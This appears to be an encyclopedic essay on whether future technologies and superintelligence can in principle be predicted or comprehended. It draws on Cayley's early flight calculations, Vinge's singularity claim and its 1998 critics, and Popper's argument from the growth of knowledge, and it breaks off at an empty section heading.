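# Whether future technologies can in principle be comprehended and predicted

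## What it means to comprehend or predict a technology

Whether people can comprehend and predict technologies that do not yet exist is a question in the philosophy of science and in futures studies. These technologies include minds as well as machines, because some writers expect engineers to build thinkers more capable than any human. One camp holds that such minds, or the growth of knowledge alone, prevent us from comprehending or predicting the future. Another holds that physics, economics, game theory and evolutionary theory will still apply to future technologies, and that we can already work out a good deal from them.

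The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because "predict" and "understand" each have several meanings. A person can be sure that a machine is possible without knowing when it will arrive, or use one for a lifetime without understanding how it works.

### Prediction

Prediction here means assigning unequal, well-founded probabilities to possible futures. It does not require certainty: a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70 percent chance has made a prediction, and a dry day does not by itself show that she made it badly. Spreading belief evenly over every possibility, for lack of any reason to favour one, does not count as prediction. Because this standard is easy to meet, anyone who claims that some future is wholly unpredictable has to show that nobody could have good grounds for giving any two outcomes different probabilities.

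The obstacle to a prediction is often practical, such as missing data or calculations that take too long. Weather forecasters in 1850 had no satellites or computers, and today's forecasters, who have both, do much better. An obstacle in principle would remain however much data and effort were added. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the moment when a particular radium atom decays is unpredictable in this sense. Yet physicists can predict very reliably what share of a gram of radium will decay in a century, so a question can be answerable even when a closely related one is unanswerable in principle.

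Obstacles to prediction also differ in which predictors they stop. A dog cannot predict an eclipse, however much data it has, but humans can. Arguments from the limits of human minds likewise concern only what humans can predict, while arguments from logic, if they work, apply to every predictor, however intelligent.

Superintelligence means a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a stricter definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", as one that far surpasses *all* the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes Good and lists nine meanings that writers have given to "technological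 singularity", the usual name for the upheaval that such machines might bring. The main groups are accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, and a "prediction horizon" beyond which forecasting fails.

The horizon idea does not follow from either of the other two. A process can be explosively fast and still have a predictable outcome, as when a powder keg burns. The horizon idea is also ambiguous. Sandberg describes a future that we cannot predict from our *current* limited knowledge and experience, which could be only a practical obstacle. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a much stronger claim, that we can know nothing of the world after superintelligence arrives.

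The definition of prediction includes the words "well-founded" to exclude lucky guesses. In the thirteenth century the friar Roger Bacon described carriages that move without animals, machines for walking on the sea floor, and a flying machine with artificial wings that beat the air. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in a passage that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, judged that everything Bacon listed had come true and called the prediction "more an act of faith than of logic". He thought all accurate long-range prediction was probably like that. Clarke's judgment of Bacon's accuracy was slightly generous, since airliners don't flap their wings, but he was right that Bacon had no calculation to support his predictions. By 1809 someone did have a calculation, which makes Clarke's wider conclusion about long-range prediction hard to accept.

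### Powered flight as seen from 1850

Suppose a well-informed engineer in 1850 wants to know about powered heavier-than-air flight. The Wright brothers will not achieve it until December 1903, but Sir George Cayley (1773–1857), a Yorkshire baronet, has been working on the problem for half a century. In 1799 he engraved the idea behind the aeroplane on a small silver disc. A fixed wing would provide lift and a separate device would provide thrust, whereas earlier would-be aviators had relied on flapping wings for both. In 1804 Cayley flew a kite-winged model. Ackroyd (2011), in *Sir George Cayley*, a technical audit of the whole record, counts it as the first aeroplane to fly.

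The best-known story about Cayley, in which his coachman glided across a dale in about 1853 and gave notice on landing, rests on weak evidence. The only witness was a granddaughter, who was about nine at the time and about eighty when she recalled it. There is better evidence that a triplane glider lifted a boy of about ten for several yards in 1849, but Cayley recorded that test in a private notebook, and his notebooks only began to surface in 1926. Our engineer therefore has only what Cayley published, above all *On Aerial Navigation*, which began to appear in 1809.

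**Is it possible?** She could have answered yes and given reasons. Cayley considered a machine that weighs 200 pounds with its pilot and has 200 square feet of wing, tilted six degrees to an airflow of 35 feet per second. He calculated that the wing would carry this weight. The air also drags the machine backward with a force equal to the weight times the tangent of the angle, about 21 pounds. Anything that pushes the machine forward with 21 pounds of force at that speed will keep it up.

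Cayley based his estimate of lift on experiments by the French Academy and his own observations of rooks, rather than on the accepted theory. That theory, which descended from Newton, made the force on a tilted plate proportional to the square of the sine of its angle. At six degrees, the force would be about one percent of that on a plate held face-on, which made flight look hopeless. The French experiments gave 40 percent. Cayley's evidence was good, though not quite as good as he made it look. Ackroyd notes that the French had probably towed models of barges, and that Cayley's own tests on flat plates had given less than a third of the lift he now assumed. His assumption was nonetheless realistic for a curved wing with a bird's proportions.

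**What are the limits?** The same numbers yield one, and a stricter one than Cayley noticed. Power is force times speed:

$$21\ \text{lb} \times 35\ \text{ft/s} = 735\ \text{ft-lb/s} \approx 1.34\ \text{horsepower}$$

Each horsepower can hold up about 150 pounds, including the engine, fuel, frame and pilot. Cayley estimated that a light steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh 153 to 163 pounds per horsepower, so it could not lift even its own weight.

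Yet Cayley, who never compared his own two figures, concluded that such an engine would lift five men. He reasoned instead from the fact that the engine did the work of six men and weighed about as much as one, and from reports that a Viennese watchmaker named Jacob Degen had just raised himself into the air by muscle alone. The reports left out the hydrogen balloon that carried most of Degen's weight.

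A careful reader in 1850 could have done so, and could have tightened the limit too, because the 21 pounds includes only the wing's drag. In 1809 Cayley reported that his full-sized glider, flown without a pilot, came down at 18 degrees, which at the same speed would lower the limit to under 50 pounds per horsepower. In 1843, apparently writing of the same machine, he gave a slope of one in eight, which would put the limit near 125. Steam engines as he knew them were too heavy even at the upper end of that wide range. According to NASA's *Engine Interactive*, the Wrights wanted 8 to 10 horsepower from an engine weighing less than 200 pounds and got about 12. *1903 Engine* lists its weight as 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower, less than a tenth of Cayley's figure for steam.

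**What will it look like?** She does less well on this. By 1850 Cayley had published the fixed curved wing, the upward slant of the wings that steadies a machine against rolling, a tail, wire bracing, and the stacked wings of the later biplane. But he favoured short, stubby wings, and he kept returning to flappers for propulsion long after he had built a toy helicopter with rotors. He never worked out how a pilot could control rolling, which a properly banked turn requires. The Wrights did so in 1899 by twisting the wings.

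Whether Cayley anticipated the internal combustion engine is harder to judge. Ackroyd finds no sign that he saw its advantages. That seems slightly unfair, since Cayley wrote in 1809 of "great advantage" in the sudden combustion of powders or fluids, and also proposed to fire a mixture of gas and air under a piston.

Cayley wrote that sustained flight would come "soon", but it took another 94 years. His remark in the same paper about "how leisurely fact follows theory" would have been a better guide to the timing. An engineer in 1850 could not have given a date, but she could have predicted that sustained flight would have to wait for an engine several times lighter for its power. That would have told her which developments to watch. She would still have gone wrong if she had assumed a lighter engine was the only thing missing, because nobody yet knew that roll control was also needed.

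Predicting a technology can mean predicting what it will do to society. Cayley expected flight to bring a new era, with families and goods travelling by air at 20 to 100 miles an hour, more safely than by sea, in vessels that might carry 500 people. This describes air transport remarkably well, and anyone who had watched the railways spread could have guessed that faster travel would mean more of it. He also hoped that England would rival the continent in flight as "a more worthy contest than that of arms", but pilots were dropping bombs by 1911. An engineer in 1850 might well have thought of aerial bombing, but it is hard to see how she could have known how much it would matter, or to whom.

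In the case of flight, the grounds for prediction are strong for possibility and limits, uneven for design, and weak for dates and consequences. This is only one case, and hindsight makes prediction look more reliable in it, because everyone who tells the story knows that flight succeeded.

### Comprehension

Comprehending a technology means grasping how or why it works, which can happen before it exists, on seeing it, or only after someone explains it. Cayley comprehended much of the aeroplane before one existed. But recognising a solution is often far easier than finding one. Suppose an engineer in 1850 is shown the Wrights' 1903 machine. She has never seen a petrol engine, but she knows pistons and Faraday's 1831 work on making electricity from magnets. When she works the controls, she sees the wings twist, and within minutes she has the idea that eluded Cayley for fifty years.

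A good mathematician of 1850 would need to be taught how other parts of a modern airliner work. She could not tell why a wing produces lift by looking at it. The rigorous theory came from Kutta and Zhukovsky in 1910, after powered flight had begun, but she could probably have learned it in weeks. The flight computer would take much longer. She would see a box with no moving parts, and she would have to learn about electrons and semiconductors before she could make sense of it. The idea of a calculating machine would not be new, though, since Cayley's friend Charles Babbage designed several.

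People who call a future technology incomprehensible may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that nobody has thought of it yet, which was once true of every invention. A stronger claim is that nobody would recognise it on sight, which is already true of plenty of existing equipment. The strongest is that no amount of teaching would enable anyone to understand it, and evidence for the weaker claims does not support this one. Nothing in aviation is close to incomprehensible in this strongest sense. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but the understanding is spread across many people who can explain their parts to one another.

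Comprehending something doesn't guarantee being able to predict it, or the reverse. Sailors had tables of high water for centuries before Newton, in 1687, explained the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun. They predicted well but could not have said why the tables worked. Biologists, by contrast, understand natural selection very well and can explain after the fact why a cave fish lost its eyes, but they seldom try to predict what a lineage will look like in a million years. They do better over short spans and under strong selective pressure, as when bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic. Similarly, a superintelligence might be predictable in some respects and still baffle us, or we might understand the principles on which it works and still fail to foresee what it does.

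Writers have taken four main positions on these questions. Vinge held that people cannot foresee a world run by minds far greater than their own. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge alone makes the future unpredictable, since nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Others hold that we can analyze the future with formal tools we already have, because physics, economics, game theory and the theory of natural selection apply to any agent, however clever. A fourth view is that we can predict results but not actions, just as a spectator can be sure a chess grandmaster will beat a novice without being able to name the moves.

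## The claim that greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unknowable

Vernor Vinge came to his view of the future through a story he could not sell. Early in his career, he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the leading American editor of science fiction. Campbell rejected it with a note saying that Vinge could not write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge recalled the letter in a collection of his fiction, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge* retells the anecdote. Vinge did publish a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is enhanced by a computer, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966.

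Campbell had a point, because a novelist has to supply what the characters think, and nobody can write down a better thought than they are able to have. A writer can make a character think faster than the writer does, by spending a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, but that method can't make the character think more deeply. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, drew a similar distinction. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life might still not produce one human insight.

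### Vinge's argument

Vinge first gave the 1993 essay as a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Computers might "wake up", either on their own or as whole networks together with their users. People might also become more intelligent through closer links with machines or through biology. In each case, he thought, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

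Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first because they tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had run into "an opaque wall across the future". A galactic empire might always have seemed like something posthumans would run, but now even an interplanetary one did. According to Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Vinge, many top writers had become unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead, whereas Isaac Asimov and Frank Herbert had set very human dramas thousands of years in the future.

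The trouble writers have in imagining such a future is weak evidence that it can't be predicted, because a forecast needs much less detail than a story, which requires particular people doing particular things. Damien Sullivan gave an example in one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). If human beings dissolved into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities, a novelist could do nothing with it, but an economist might observe only a modest rise in national product.

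Vinge never numbered the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To forecast technology and its effects, people extrapolate, and in doing so they take a good deal for granted about whoever will be inventing things and deciding how to use them.
2. What they take for granted comes from experience of human beings: how fast they work, what they want, what they find hard.
3. Once superintelligence exists, it will do the inventing and the deciding.
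4. So forecasts that take human inventors for granted will fail.
5. Nobody can put a better model in place of the old one, because no mind can model another that is far above it.
6. So nothing can be known of the world after superintelligence arrives.

The first four steps, if accepted, show only that one familiar method breaks down. Concluding that we can know nothing about the future also requires the fifth step, which turns Campbell's note into a general principle. It further requires an assumption Vinge never stated, that all knowledge of the future must come through a model of the people who will make it. That assumption is false, since George Cayley's figures put a limit on what a steam engine could lift into the air, whoever built the aeroplane.

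Vinge supported the argument mostly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He wrote that such a world would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

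These are descriptions of the world after the Singularity, which is supposed to be unknowable. Vinge wrote that our "best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. If nothing could be known about that world, no guess about it would be better than another.

### What von Neumann and Good had said

Vinge quoted two forerunners. In a 1958 tribute to his late friend John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. Ulam also said nothing about prediction in that sentence. People can foresee the end of a way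 of life, as when engineers are about to flood their valley for a reservoir.

Broderick (2012) complained that people often deny Vinge his due priority by citing this conversation. He was right, because neither superintelligence nor unknowability comes up in it.

I. J. Good wrongly thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected the resulting intelligence explosion to leave human intelligence "far behind". But he didn't conclude that nobody could know what would follow. He said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition matters only if docile and unruly machines would lead to different futures. Vinge added the claim that the future would be unknowable. He thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences,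 and that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

### The 1998 exchange

By 1998 the idea had become a favourite topic among people interested in the far future, and the economist Robin Hanson wanted it examined properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) says he invited thirty-four people to comment. Thirteen accepted, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September. The commentators had both Vinge's essay and his blunter remark that things are "completely unknowable" once machines become smarter than humans.

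Hanson had spent part of that July arguing on the same list with people who took this literally. One of them, Dan Clemmensen, held that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence, except those that the laws of physics rule out. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think how to calculate a black hole's temperature either, but that other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look up black holes or ask an expert, but that there was no literature on the motives of superintelligences.

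Hanson (1998), in the message *Re: The Singularity*, replied that knowledge isn't sorted by the year to which it applies. He argued that the best experts on banking already knew things that bear on banking after superintelligence, even though no book had that title. People in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had, and he expected them to know a little more ten years later. He saw no point beyond which foresight suddenly fails, as eyesight does at the horizon.

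Two days later Hanson put the challenge more sharply. Predicting things further off is always harder, so anyone who believes in a wall has to show that a special date is coming and that passing it adds a further difficulty. Vinge does have a candidate for that date, the day when the inventors stop being human, and a reason to expect extra difficulty after it, but he has no reason to think prediction becomes impossible. Hanson's opponent, who signed himself Eugene L., said that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a "vast region of predictability" between a toy and the incomprehensible.

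Hanson had also offered a paper in which he derived some post-singularity behaviour mathematically. Clemmensen (1998) enjoyed it but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would work and what it would want. That is a fair complaint against any single model, but if some assumptions about a superintelligence are more reasonable than others, some futures are more probable than others, which Clemmensen had denied.

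The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen invited commentators, thought that "the singularity" had come to cover three separate ideas: verticality (progress becomes almost vertically steep), superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom doubted unpredictability even if the other two were true. He stressed that it was a very strong claim, since it meant that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had", not just that we have little of it now.

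If greater-than-human intelligence made the future unknowable, Bostrom argued, nobody would have any reason to bring superintelligence about in one way rather than another, because nobody could tell how present actions would affect the result. This doesn't refute the claim, which could be true and leave us with nothing useful to do. But it does raise a problem for Vinge, who in 1993 compared humanity to someone starting an avalanche, free to set the initial conditions so that things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, but anyone who recommends even a hesitant nudge must think that it makes some outcomes more likely.

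Bostrom then suggested how a forecast might work. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its goals, and with very advanced technology it could reshape the world to achieve them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfies one of those values. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. It works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, a condition he discussed only briefly.

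Bostrom allowed that a forecaster might predict the future without fully understanding it. Someone who knew that the universe was going to contain as much pleasure as possible might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter that required, or to imagine how it would feel to live there. In that sense, he thought, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still usefully predict many aspects of their behaviour.

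The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by machines, since a prediction need not be certain. Nielsen found three hypotheses in Vinge's position. The "Dominant AI Hypothesis" is that machines will soon dominate every area of life in which human superiority used to matter. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" is that we cannot make any predictions beyond that point. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" is that new technology will enable anything that physics allows, so there is no use in trying.

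Nielsen considered it highly questionable that machines would become dominant. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can also both be said to dominate the Earth, yet they don't compete for the same niche. Nielsen thought it far too pessimistic to call the future incomprehensible and give up on understanding it, because physicists and computer scientists still had much to work out about what no machine can do. He was less hopeful about predicting social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in a world we know.

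Some commentators worried that the word "unknowable" discouraged discussion. Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick both quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint that many conversations simply stop when someone announces that we cannot predict anything about the post-singularity world, much as believers close an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis, and he begged Vinge to rebuke those fans. The critics cared so much about wording because a person who believes that something is unknowable has a reason to stop investigating it, though this effect has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

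Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence, made the boldest case for a complete break. He argued that our expectations ultimately rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and game theory among mortals, and that "none of these principles survive". A superintelligent designer would override natural selection. Game theory requires several agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and such agents might not exist.

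Yudkowsky attacked the tools that the critics wanted to keep, so his argument matters more than another analogy would, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. If only one agent existed, game theory would have nothing to apply to, but it wouldn't be false, and having only one agent would itself be a reason to expect some things and not others. His example for physics was a flying basketball, which he thought a hideous waste of particles that could be computing. But a superintelligence that turned basketballs into computers would still be obeying the laws of physics.

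### Goldfish and insects

Vinge liked to say that we would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand us. Hanson doubted that minds can be ranked so that each is unable to understand those well above it. He argued that the best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a wide range of results. Goldfish don't understand people, seemingly because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they also know a fair amount about minds in general. The best account of some future mind might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to us. Groups can also often cope with complexity that a single person cannot.

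Even if a general mind can understand anything given time and a good teacher, which is a large question in itself, Hanson has not removed the whole difficulty. An engineer in 1850 could have learned how a flight computer works, but only from someone who already knew, and her ability to learn would not have helped her foresee one. Before a superintelligence exists, nobody can explain its inventions, so people might have no idea what they will be, even if they could understand them afterwards. This is still a much milder predicament than that of a goldfish, which could not understand the inventions even if someone explained them.

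Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged a similar analogy, in which we are to posthumans as insects are to us. He observed that insects probably don't understand anything, so it makes little sense to ask whether they understand humans. But evolution has built a kind of model of the world into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals. It models a human being as a "possible threat", which is limited but correct, since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have long lived off humanity without any grasp of what people are doing. Finney (1998) concluded that we might likewise "draw some simple conclusions" about how posthumans will behave, while their mental life remains far beyond anything we can imagine.

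Finney's insect example is a good reply to anyone who says that a much lesser mind can predict *nothing* about a greater one. But it isn't very comforting, and Finney chose insects that have done well. The Rocky Mountain locust, which swarmed over the American plains in the 1870s, was extinct soon after 1900, probably because settlers ploughed up the river valleys where it bred, a danger its model of the world didn't cover. The successful insects owe their models to long trial and error in which the ones that got it wrong died. Humans facing a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history, although they can reason about a danger before they meet it, which no insect can.

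In a message headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called "battling analogies" basically unresolvable and preferred to argue about how a specific artificial mind would develop. He was right that comparisons with goldfish or fleas cannot settle what a superintelligence would be like. But an analogy can still provide a counterexample, as Finney's does.

### Vinge's answer

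Audiences used to doubt that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind, but Vinge noticed that the most frequent criticism was now of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He restated his position, saying that the creation of superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and thought it "still very credible".

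Hanson held that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this view. He offered some points that gave him an intuition against it, but conceded that several of them assumed that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems. He still supported the strong version because of this intuition, but wrote that a "more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

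Most of what goes on in a human mind already happens outside awareness. Vinge suggested that such a superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than ours, supported by a vast number of unconscious processes that gather and correlate information for it. From outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. If he was right, people might understand quite well what such a being wanted and decided, but have no idea how it knew what it knew.

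The word "singularity" suited the milder claim better than many of Vinge's readers supposed. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a passage in which Vinge denied meaning that any variable would become infinite. He told the 1998 commentators that he had borrowed the word from physics and mathematics, for a point at which a simple account stops working and "some more complicated description is necessary". That leaves open that somebody might find that description.

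One member of the list, Michael Lorrey, suggested that "horizon" would be more accurate. As people become more intelligent they see further ahead, so the limit of their vision keeps receding and they never reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. But he doubted that they would still be the same person after so large a change, which he compared to the change from a four-celled embryo to a child. The wall he described therefore limits what human beings as they are now can foresee.

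In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word. This reading was generous, since Vinge had just said that he leaned towards the strong version. Hanson then turned to timing. Most thoughtful people, he argued, would grant that a billion years of progress could produce a world very hard for us to imagine, but Vinge made the radical claim that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson found little support for that claim except the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. He objected that growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

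Vinge replied by repeating his two points and adding that they did not specify what the posthuman environment would be like. Hanson then gave up, writing "Uncle" and saying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Mitchell Porter ended the two weeks of discussion by announcing that he had settled the main questions with a coin, which was as good a method as any if nothing could be known about the matter. One result was that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

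In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) himself ranked possible futures by likelihood, putting a very sudden takeoff through widely distributed systems first and a failure ever to master complex software second. The ranking covers only how superintelligence would arrive or fail to arrive, so it is consistent with the future being unknowable after that point. But he also speculated about what would come after, and said that if the transition turned out to be gradual, it was "a matter of life and death" that people do so. He attached a scenario to his replies in which minds merge and divide as business corporations do, and the losers of a competition go on contributing what they know. He playfully introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

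In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recommended the same approach to others. He advised against trusting any trend extrapolation or single grand projection, and preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each, though he admitted that they would not cover every surprise. He nevertheless kept his intuition. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban) reprints a 2008 interview in which he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people and repeated the goldfish analogy. In the talk summarised in Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, he still held that what lay beyond the likely transformation was unknowable.

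### How much of the claim is left

The strong version of this claim is untenable. Its best-known defender had no decisive argument for it and kept writing things that were worth writing only if it was false. The one premise that would establish it, that a lesser mind can know nothing about a greater one, is false, because even a butterfly can know enough about a person to get out of the way.

The milder version is much harder to refute, and Hanson was a little unfair to treat it as a truism. A forecaster can use it to sort her beliefs by how much they depend on the inventors and decision-makers being human. Beliefs about what a given amount of energy can lift don't depend on that, but beliefs about what people will want, or how quickly they will adopt something, depend on it heavily. An engineer in 1850 trying to foresee flight would already have been least reliable about dates and social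 consequences, even though she shared a human nature with everyone who would later build and fly the machines.

Experts in many subjects hold some beliefs that are true of any agent and others about how humans behave. Hanson's banking expert knows that a bank which has lent out its deposits cannot repay everyone at once, whoever the depositors are. She also knows how frightened people behave when they hear a rumour that their bank is failing, but superintelligent depositors might well surprise her by behaving differently.

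## The argument that future knowledge cannot be known in advance

Vinge placed the limit of prediction at the arrival of minds greater than ours. Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that people can never foresee their own history, because they keep learning things and what they learn changes what they do. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so if it is correct, it applied to an engineer in 1850 as much as it applies to us.

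### Popper's five steps

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its later stages, as Marxists claimed to have worked out the fall of capitalism. He published *The Poverty of Historicism* as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. In the preface to the book he admitted that he had so far shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now offered a refutation:

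1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that forecasts history as theoretical physics forecasts the planets.
5. So historicists have misconceived their basic aim, and historicism collapses.

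The first step is hard to deny, and Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions must accept it. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper found convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason from the preface: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

Popper said that his argument applies to historical developments only so far as new knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that most scientific predictions are conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so they know that the conditions will hold. Human society is neither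 isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against mistaking a trend, such as the regular fall in the cost of some technologies, for a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

Conditional predictions can still be useful. For example, Cayley's figures on flight supported the prediction that if someone built a light enough engine, a fixed wing would carry it.

### A machine that predicts itself

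Popper admitted that his case for the second step was not a proof, but he believed he had given one in his two-part 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. Takács traces the later debate about self-prediction to this paper and says Popper derived his result from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel.

On this argument, a calculating machine could not predict all its own future states, even in a world that runs entirely on deterministic laws. It would need a complete description of its present state, but storing that description changes the machine. The description then needs an addition, and storing the addition changes the machine again. The hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same problem with his autobiography. After a year of writing, he has covered only the first day of his life, and he realises he will never catch up.

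A simpler construction, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s, leads to the same limit. Someone wires a lamp to the machine so that the lamp lights whenever the machine predicts darkness and stays dark whenever the machine predicts light. Every prediction the machine makes about the lamp will be false, although nothing in the set-up is random and an observer in another room could predict the lamp correctly every time. Rummens and Cuypers use the term "embedded predictability" for the ability of part of a universe to predict every future event in it. They argue that even a fully deterministic universe does not make this possible, though an observer outside the universe could in principle predict every event.

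Popper extended his result from machines to societies. Scientists who exchange results also form a predictor, though a more complicated one, so he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. This conclusion is stronger than the construction can support. The lamp example rules out only a machine that must get everything right and whose answers affect what it is predicting. The same machine could still predict, quite reliably, that the lamp will need a new bulb within ten years.

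A forecast doesn't always defeat itself by becoming public, either. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions in advance. Suppose a radio station announces what share of drivers will take the bridge tomorrow, and some drivers who expect a queue use the tunnel instead. If the station announces a share $x$, the share who actually take the bridge might be

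$$f(x) = 0.8 - 0.6x$$

If the station announces 20 percent, 68 percent turn up, and if it announces 80 percent, only 32 percent do. But if it announces 50 percent, 50 percent turn up and the forecast is correct. As long as turnout changes without sudden jumps as the announced share changes, at least one forecast will always match the turnout it produces. No such forecast exists for the lamp because it has only two states.

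### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's second step with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it himself.

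MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. He considered this one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others were people's inability to predict choices they have not yet made, their attempts to outguess one another in strategic situations, and accident.

In the story, someone thinks of a device and invents it at the same time. With most technologies, the idea comes long before the invention. During the century between Cayley's silver disc and the Wrights' first flight, anyone who knew of the idea could have predicted the aeroplane without inventing it. The same is true today of commercial fusion power and superintelligence. People have already thought of both, so any difficulty in forecasting them must have another cause.

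A Stone Age forecaster could predict something about the wheel without being able to describe it. She could predict, for example, that someone will find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. If she has watched people try sledges and then rollers, with some improvement each time, she has decent grounds for this prediction, though it is much less informative than a drawing of a wheel would be.

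### What follows from not knowing

In his second step, Popper conflates the claim that people cannot now have knowledge they do not yet have, which is true by definition, with the claim that they can know nothing *about* that knowledge, which does not follow. Someone about to multiply 48,317 by 62,905 doesn't know the answer, but she can tell before she starts that it will be about three billion and end in 5.

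David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, blamed the confusion on Popper's definition of future knowledge, which includes only what nobody knows now. A correct prediction of what scientists will later accept therefore doesn't count as future knowledge, and future knowledge stays unpredictable however much people predict. Gordon compared Popper to a professor who tells his students that they won't know the answers to some of the exam questions, because people can't know answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

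Gordon would bet that people will make enormous discoveries that nobody now expects. But his evidence is the long record of past surprises, which can only show how common surprises have been and in which fields. Popper said that his conclusion held "for strictly logical reasons", but logic alone doesn't support it. Peter Urbach, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, where Popper had taught, was harsher. In a 1978 paper, he concluded that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid.

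### Mendeleev's missing element

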